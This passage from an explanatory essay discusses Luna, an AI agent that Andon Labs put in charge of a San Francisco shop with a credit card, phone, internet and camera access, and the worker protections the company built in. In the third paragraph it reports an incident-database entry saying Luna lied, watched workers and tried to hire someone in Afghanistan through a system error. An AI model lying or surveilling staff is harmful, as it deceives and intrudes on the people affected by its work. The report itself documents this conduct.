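Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by letting them run businesses, provides a clearer case. It put an agent called Luna in charge of a shop in San Francisco. According to the trade news site Blooloop, Luna also received a company credit card, a phone number, internet access and a view through the security cameras. It found painters online, instructed them by phone, and interviewed and hired staff. Andon Labs explained that robots couldn't yet do much of the physical work.

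Luna had no cheap substitute for a painter, so R in the earlier rule was higher than the price of a painter's work. But Andon Labs set the goal and supplied the money, so we can't tell whether an agent would have paid a painter with its own money, or would have kept doing so once a robot could do the job.

The company also limited how Luna could treat its staff. Andon Labs describes its shops and cafés as having no human decision-makers, but it built in protections for the workers (Fortune, 2026). The workers may have needed these protections. OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, records that Luna lied, watched workers and, because of a system error, tried to hire someone in Afghanistan.

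Andon Labs formally employs the shop's two full-time workers, according to Shopifreaks' *Andon Labs scales its AI-run vending machine experiment into autonomous AI-operated stores* (2026). If Luna stopped paying them, they could still claim their wages from the company.
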